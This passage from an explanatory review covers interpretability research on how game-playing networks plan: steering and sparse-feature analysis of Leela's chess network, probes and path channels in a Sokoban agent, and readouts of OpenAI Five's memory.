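where π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the concept's score. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 7 − 12 = −5. If the next layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the preference rises to 9 − 4 = 5. Across ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on making threats.

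To test whether this shift causes the errors, the researchers used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. They calculated which change in a layer's activations would most affect the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the layer 13 activations in the opposite direction on all 64 squares. The push was large, at half the activations' usual length.

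On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed, but failed on 129 that it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also in the general set. Random directions worked much less well, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network.

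This is good evidence that the activations linked to safe play influence the network's choice of move, but weaker evidence that the network had already found each solution and rejected it for safety. With the same steering, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Some of the recovered puzzles may therefore have needed only a general push towards attacking moves, which puzzles tend to reward. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles still fits the researchers' explanation. They acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference, and that Stockfish's concepts may not match the network's.

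Avoiding sacrifices is reasonable in most games, because giving up a piece usually loses. The full network is also about 600 Elo points stronger than layer 13, so what the final layer adds is evidently useful overall. In these puzzles it leads to the wrong move, although the training method would have favoured the right one. Leela's network learns to copy the results of tree searches, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran such searches on the forgotten puzzles, the most-visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. Positions like these probably never came up in training.

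### Why the full program recovers

Search can repair these errors because it also uses the network's estimate of who is winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, that estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network preferred.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.60 and the winning sacrifice 0.16. The search tries each once and gets values of 0.2 and 0.7. With the selection formula used for AlphaGo and a constant of 1.5, the quiet move scores 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84 and the sacrifice scores 0.7 + 0.17 = 0.87. The search therefore tries the sacrifice again, and the move's good value will outweigh its low starting probability unless deeper positions turn out badly.

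Sandmann and colleagues ran the full program on the forgotten puzzles, varying the limit on how many positions it could examine. They also tested a version that took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions examined | Solved, normal network | Solved, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
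| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row is zero because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. In the rest of the table, even a very small search corrects more than half of the errors, but the program has to search longer to find the solution because of the final layer's mistake. Taking moves from the second-to-last layer does not fix the problem in general, because without search that version failed 23.3% of the puzzles that the normal network solved.

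### Replacing the network's parts with sparse features

The tests so far look for particular things, such as the third move or a preference for safety. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow everything that contributes to a move chosen by BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network.

Because superposition gives single units several meanings, Lin and colleagues trained a replacement for each part of each layer. A replacement receives the same input as the original and learns to produce nearly the same output, but it has many more units, called *sparse features*, and only a few of them may be active at once. Each feature is active only occasionally, so it is more likely to have a single meaning. One kind of replacement stands in for the attention heads, which move information between squares, and another for the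 calculations on each square.

To trace a candidate move, the researchers remove one feature at a time and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, then remove each of these in turn to see which later features it influences. They call the resulting diagram of features and connections a *reasoning pathway*.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) had already looked for sparse features in Leela that distinguish good continuations from bad ones, but a classifier based on them separated the two only weakly. The new method connects features across the whole network and tests how they affect the chosen move.

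### A mate in one at 28.8%

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7. The researchers found three features that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Removing their contributions lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, so other features must carry similar information. Pushing the contributions past zero to the opposite sign lowered it to 0.7%. This stronger intervention confirms that the network responds to such information, but exaggerates how much the three features normally contribute.

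The mate also depends on a black knight on g7, which blocks Black's rook on f7 from capturing on h7. One feature, which marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its row, was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. This is one of their more convincing results because they had predicted the direction of the change from the feature's label.

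Lin and colleagues have a less complete explanation for why the network underrates the mate. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the mate's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but deleting the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and they suggest that the network gives too much weight to such defensive relationships. But steering a later feature related to queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with the 62-point rise they wanted to explain, so they have explained only part of how the pawn feature leads to the error.

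They also describe the network's choice as more conservative than the mate. This is odd, because the pawn capture on g7 gives check, so this position may not be an example of the bias towards quiet moves that Sandmann and colleagues found.

### How well do the labels fit?

How well we can interpret a pathway depends on how well its features are labelled. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for selected features and compared each rule with its feature's activity. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and *recall* is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active.

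| What the label says the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an enemy rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook would give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

For every 1,000 squares that fit the rule in the last row, the feature is active on 100, and also on about 49 squares that do not fit it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides broad ideas into narrower ones, so each feature covers only some cases of a mating threat. Other features may cover the rest, or the label may leave out a condition that the network requires.

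Low recall makes it risky to draw conclusions from an inactive feature. If the mate-threat feature is inactive, the network may still have detected the threat with another feature. The rook-coverage feature from the example has a recall of only 23.8%, so its absence on h7 would not by itself show that the network treats the pawn as unprotected. The experiment that copied the feature's activation is better evidence because it changed the network's output. Low recall also means that a pathway can show which features are active in one position without providing a rule for predicting which will be active in the next.

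Three chess players, with ratings from about 1,000 to over 2,100, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. The features for calculations on single squares averaged 4.15, those for attention 3.73, and the network's ordinary units 2.05. The sparse features are clearly easier to describe than the original units, but the panel was small and the players did not have to predict any moves. Some features were impossible to interpret, and the replacements do not reproduce the original network exactly.

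### Is this planning?

All three studies found that information about pieces, threats or later moves affects the network's choice before any search begins, and that in the late layers this information moves towards the squares of the candidate move. In many of the selected puzzles, the network therefore does more than recognise a first move that looks good.

"Planning" usually means considering several possible moves, working out where each leads and choosing by comparing the results. Jenner and colleagues tested only one continuation per puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves, which is closer to planning but does not show that it chooses between them by their outcomes.

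Lin and colleagues describe the network's processing as "parallel reasoning" because different moves depend on largely different features. They listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, then divided the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features across the two lists. The average was 7%, equivalent to the lists sharing about 13 features. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, it was 1.6%. But the network computes each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends, so some separation follows from its design. Two moves could depend on different features even if the network never compared where they lead.

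Pattern recognition that covers several moves could also explain the results. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a pawn must capture and a rook can reach h4. Applying this pattern would require combining information from g6 and h4, so patching h4 would affect the network's output and a probe could find the rook move there. A general method for working out consequences should also succeed with unfamiliar arrangements of pieces, while a stock of patterns would fail more often as positions became less like those in training. The puzzles cannot separate these explanations, because they all come from ordinary human games and only those the network solved were included.

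The network runs the same 15 layers for every position, while a tree search can keep examining replies for as long as a position requires. This is how the full program finds the sacrifices that its network would not play on its own.

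## Has anyone worked out how a whole agent makes its plans?

The studies of Leela's network traced parts of the computation behind single moves. The most complete account of how an agent forms a whole plan comes from a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. It may take many moves to discover that a push has lost the level, which is why researchers often use Sokoban to test planning.

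Most of the studies use a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge. In the version that researchers have analysed most closely, the agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 for each step.

### A network suspected of planning

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC. It combines convolutional layers like DQN's with an LSTM memory like OpenAI Five's. The usual version has three layers and runs through them three times for every step in the game, with each run called a *tick*. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square, so the whole memory can be laid over the board as 96 grids. The network has about 1.29 million weights, fewer than DQN.

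"Model-free" means that the network has no separate part trained to predict what a move leads to, as MuZero has. It also has no tree search, and it learned from rewards with a policy-gradient method. Yet Guez and colleagues found three signs of planning:

- It solved 99% of ordinary levels it had never seen, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without a memory.
- It had trained with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.
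- When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, although nothing on the board had changed.

The third result is the strongest hint of planning, because a network that only matched each position to a stored response would gain nothing from seeing the same position again. But Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour and left the mechanism open, so rules of thumb that take several ticks to compute might produce the same results.

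### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC and looked for a plan in its activations. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square.

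These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the routes grew from both ends, and when a route ran into an obstacle, a longer one replaced it. Bush and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but they also measured the plans in 1,000 games in which the agent had to stand still for five steps. Over the 15 extra ticks this gave the network, the predictions matched the agent's later moves more and more closely.

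They then edited the plan by steering. Adding a probe's direction to a square's activations should write the corresponding arrow there. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then wrote "never" on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan, although the levels were simple and came from rotating and reflecting only 25 designs of each type.

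Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult levels with a DRC they had trained. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing was harder than in the simple levels. They succeeded in sending a box in a particular new direction in 49.3% of cases, and in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5%. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. In most cases, the network also formed a better plan as soon as the editing stopped.

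### Walking in circles

The agent in the 2024 study sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured these circles because they give the network more ticks of computation before it commits to a push.

Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. The researchers scored how well the plan matched the agent's later moves, from 0 to 100. The average score was 51 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at the same stage of other games. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 during other steps.

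Better evidence came from giving the network extra time in other ways. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent followed the same path as it had after circling for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to wait for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited instead of circling. A few circles may still be accidental, but most appear to give the network more time to compute.

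### How the network stores a route

The probes showed that the network has a plan but not how it builds one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and found that they could read much of the plan without probes. Some channels stand for a direction. If a "box down" channel is active on a square, the agent will later push a box down from that square.

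| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Planned agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Planned moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the *path channels*. The short-term ones cover roughly the next ten moves, and the long-term ones cover the moves after that. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the first push is over.

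### One route from start to finish

Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two to the right to reach its target. The target has walls below it and to its right, and the floor is open everywhere else. The agent could push the box down first or right first, and both routes are equally long.

1. **Starting.** Filters that respond to the picture activate "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also activate "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, because a box could reach the target from either.
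2. **Extending.** Other filters, which the researchers call *kernels*, carry activity from each square to its neighbours. If "down" is active on the box's square, a kernel activates it on the square below, which is where the push would leave the box. Other kernels work backwards from the target. Weaker ones switch direction, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets send negative signals to the path channels, which keep the route from running into a wall or past the target.
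4. **Choosing.** Both routes are now in the channels, but they require different pushes from the box's square. The "down" and "right" channels suppress each other there, and each reinforces itself.
5. **Acting.** To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it. A kernel therefore copies "box down" to an "agent down" channel, one square higher. The agent's channels build a path to that square, and further channels pick out the next step and pass it to the network's output.

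A simplified calculation shows how the fourth step can break a tie. Suppose "down" and "right" both start at 0.5. Each round, the new value of "down" is 1.5 times its old value minus the old value of "right". The rule for "right" is the same, with "down" subtracted and a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5. After one round, "down" is 0.25 and "right" is 0.20. After two, they are 0.175 and 0.03, and after three, "right" is below zero. The real network uses a more complicated formula, but its kernels also reinforce "down" slightly more than "right". In a level like this one, it settled on "down" by the end of the second step.

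A route can also fail after the network has extended it a long way. In one larger level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight up past a possible turn, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The second wall produced a negative value, which the same kernels that had extended the route carried back along it. The route faded back to the missed turn, and a new one grew from there to the box, a process programmers call *backtracking*.

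Each kernel moves activity by only one square at a time, so longer routes take more ticks to connect. This would explain why the agent benefits from standing still or walking in circles.

### How the researchers tested each part

Taufeeque and colleagues could predict what should go wrong when they changed part of the mechanism, as the CoinRun team had done with buzzsaws.

| Part | What the researchers changed | What happened |
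|---|---|---|
| Storing the plan | Cleared the path channels' memory at every step | Success rate fell by 57.6% |
| Storing the plan | Cleared the other 37 channels' memory instead | Success rate fell by 10.5% |
| Directions | Edited the box channels to cause a different action | Worked in 86.3% of cases |
| Choosing | Cut the kernels between "down" and "right" | Both routes stayed active |
| Backtracking | Made the negative value at the wall positive | The planned route went through the wall |
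| Extending | Strengthened the kernels that update the memory by 20% | Solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15 |

There are more path channels than other channels, so the first two rows are not quite comparable. But clearing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

Because the wall experiment is a single example, the researchers repeated the backtracking test on cases from 512 levels where a planned move had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive kept the move active in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because those channels also have negative values for other reasons, such as competition between routes.

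Another experiment tested why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. The researchers started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already in its memory, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to favour the route that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one, rather than compare their lengths. Someone who had only watched the agent would probably have said that it chose routes to save steps.

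Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not unique to one training run. It may still be specific to this network design and to Sokoban.

### How much is still unexplained?

There is no single figure for the share of behaviour that the mechanism leaves unexplained. The closest measure is that 21 of the 96 channels (22%) have no clear meaning, but those channels may have very little effect on behaviour. All 21 are among the 37 channels outside the plan, and clearing the memory of those 37 lowered the success rate by about a tenth.

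The labels are also only approximate. When the researchers predicted the activity of the box channels from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation with the real activity was 0.66, so the labels account for a little under half of the variation. For the agent channels it was 0.51, or about a quarter. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these figures lower limits, because their simple formula could not represent rejected routes or the gradual growth of a plan. The kernels in their diagrams are also averages, and most of the individual kernels they display lack the ideal pattern.

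They list two kinds of behaviour they cannot explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first. This saves walking, but they do not know how the agent decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the whole plan for no apparent reason.

A direct test would be to write a program that contains only the mechanism the paper describes and measure how often it chooses the same action as the network. Until someone does this, the paper's own description, "partially reverse-engineered", is fair.

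Whether the network searches for a plan depends on how search is defined. In 2024 the team reported, with low confidence, that it did not, because they had found no sign that the network gave each plan a value and picked the best. The 2025 study found competing routes in the channels and a mechanism that selects one of them. It likens the strength of a route's activity to a value, but that strength doesn't measure how many steps the route takes. The network builds alternative routes, drops those that hit obstacles and acts on the one that remains, which is much closer to ordinary planning than anything the researchers demonstrated in Leela.

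Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label is defensible if "goal" means only that the network builds routes that end on targets.

### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

No comparable account exists for OpenAI Five, but three of its developers looked for plans in its memory. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict later events from the LSTM's activations, including which enemy building a hero would attack, where on the map it would go, and whether it would soon kill an enemy or die.

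The target for each prediction is 1 just before the event and shrinks with every decision before that:

target = (1 − 1/900)ᵀ

where T is the number of decisions until the event. OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second, so an attack one minute away is 450 decisions away and has a target of 0.61. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so the true target was often unknown. In those cases the program used the readout's own prediction at the end of the slice, much as temporal-difference learning uses the next estimate of a position's value.

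Raiman and colleagues report that the readouts could predict attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the world champions OG, the readouts predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared after an enemy hero arrived to defend it. Other predictions were wrong, including one that a hero would die, when in fact it narrowly escaped.

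These results show that the memory contains information about the future, but that information need not be a plan. An experienced spectator can often tell which tower a team will attack from the heroes' positions and strength. The readouts had several layers, so they could have made the same prediction from a description of the current situation. Bush and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation in Sokoban by comparing their readouts with ones trained on the game data alone. Raiman and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

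The readouts also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, so the agent's memory held information about attacks that the agent had not planned. An editing experiment could have helped to separate forecasts from plans. If changing the activations linked to one tower had sent the team to another, it would have shown that the memory was guiding the attack. The researchers did not run such an experiment, so their work does not explain how OpenAI Five chose its objectives.

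### From Sokoban to an agent that beats champions

OpenAI Five has more than 120 times as many weights as the Sokoban network, and size is only one obstacle to working out how it plans. The table compares the two networks, using figures from Berner and colleagues for OpenAI Five.

| | Sokoban network | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.29 million | 159 million |
| Numbers in the input | 300 | about 16,000 |
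| Possible actions at each step | 4 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Decisions per game | up to 120 | about 20,000 |
| Units in the memory | 9,600 | 4,096 for each hero |

OpenAI Five's memory is smaller than the Sokoban network's, but the Sokoban network's is easier to read because it is laid out like the board. Each unit belongs to a particular square, and the network applies the same small kernels across the whole board, so a kernel that extends a route in one corner does the same in every other. OpenAI Five's memory is a single list of 4,096 units, and a researcher cannot tell from a unit's place in the list whether it concerns a tower, a hero or a mixture of several things. The LSTM that contains these units has about 134 million weights, 84% of the network's total.

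The researchers also knew what a Sokoban plan should look like. It is a series of pushes in four directions, and nothing on the board moves unless the agent moves it. A plan in Dota 2 might be to attack a tower if two enemies stay away and retreat otherwise, and it depends on four teammates and five opponents, some of them out of sight. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts such a plan needs, so researchers might miss parts of it even if the network stored them clearly.

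Some of the methods should also work on OpenAI Five. Researchers could edit its memory, compare the readouts with ones trained on the game data, and separate mixed units into sparse features, as others have done with Leela. They could learn what some of the activations do this way, but it would not be practical to go through every channel by hand, as Taufeeque and colleagues did.

Other networks may also plan differently. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without a memory and in a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man, but they don't explain either network's mechanism in the same detail. KataGo's network might be better to study next than OpenAI Five, because its channels are also laid out like the board. But in Go the opponent chooses every second move, so a single route across the board could not represent a whole plan.
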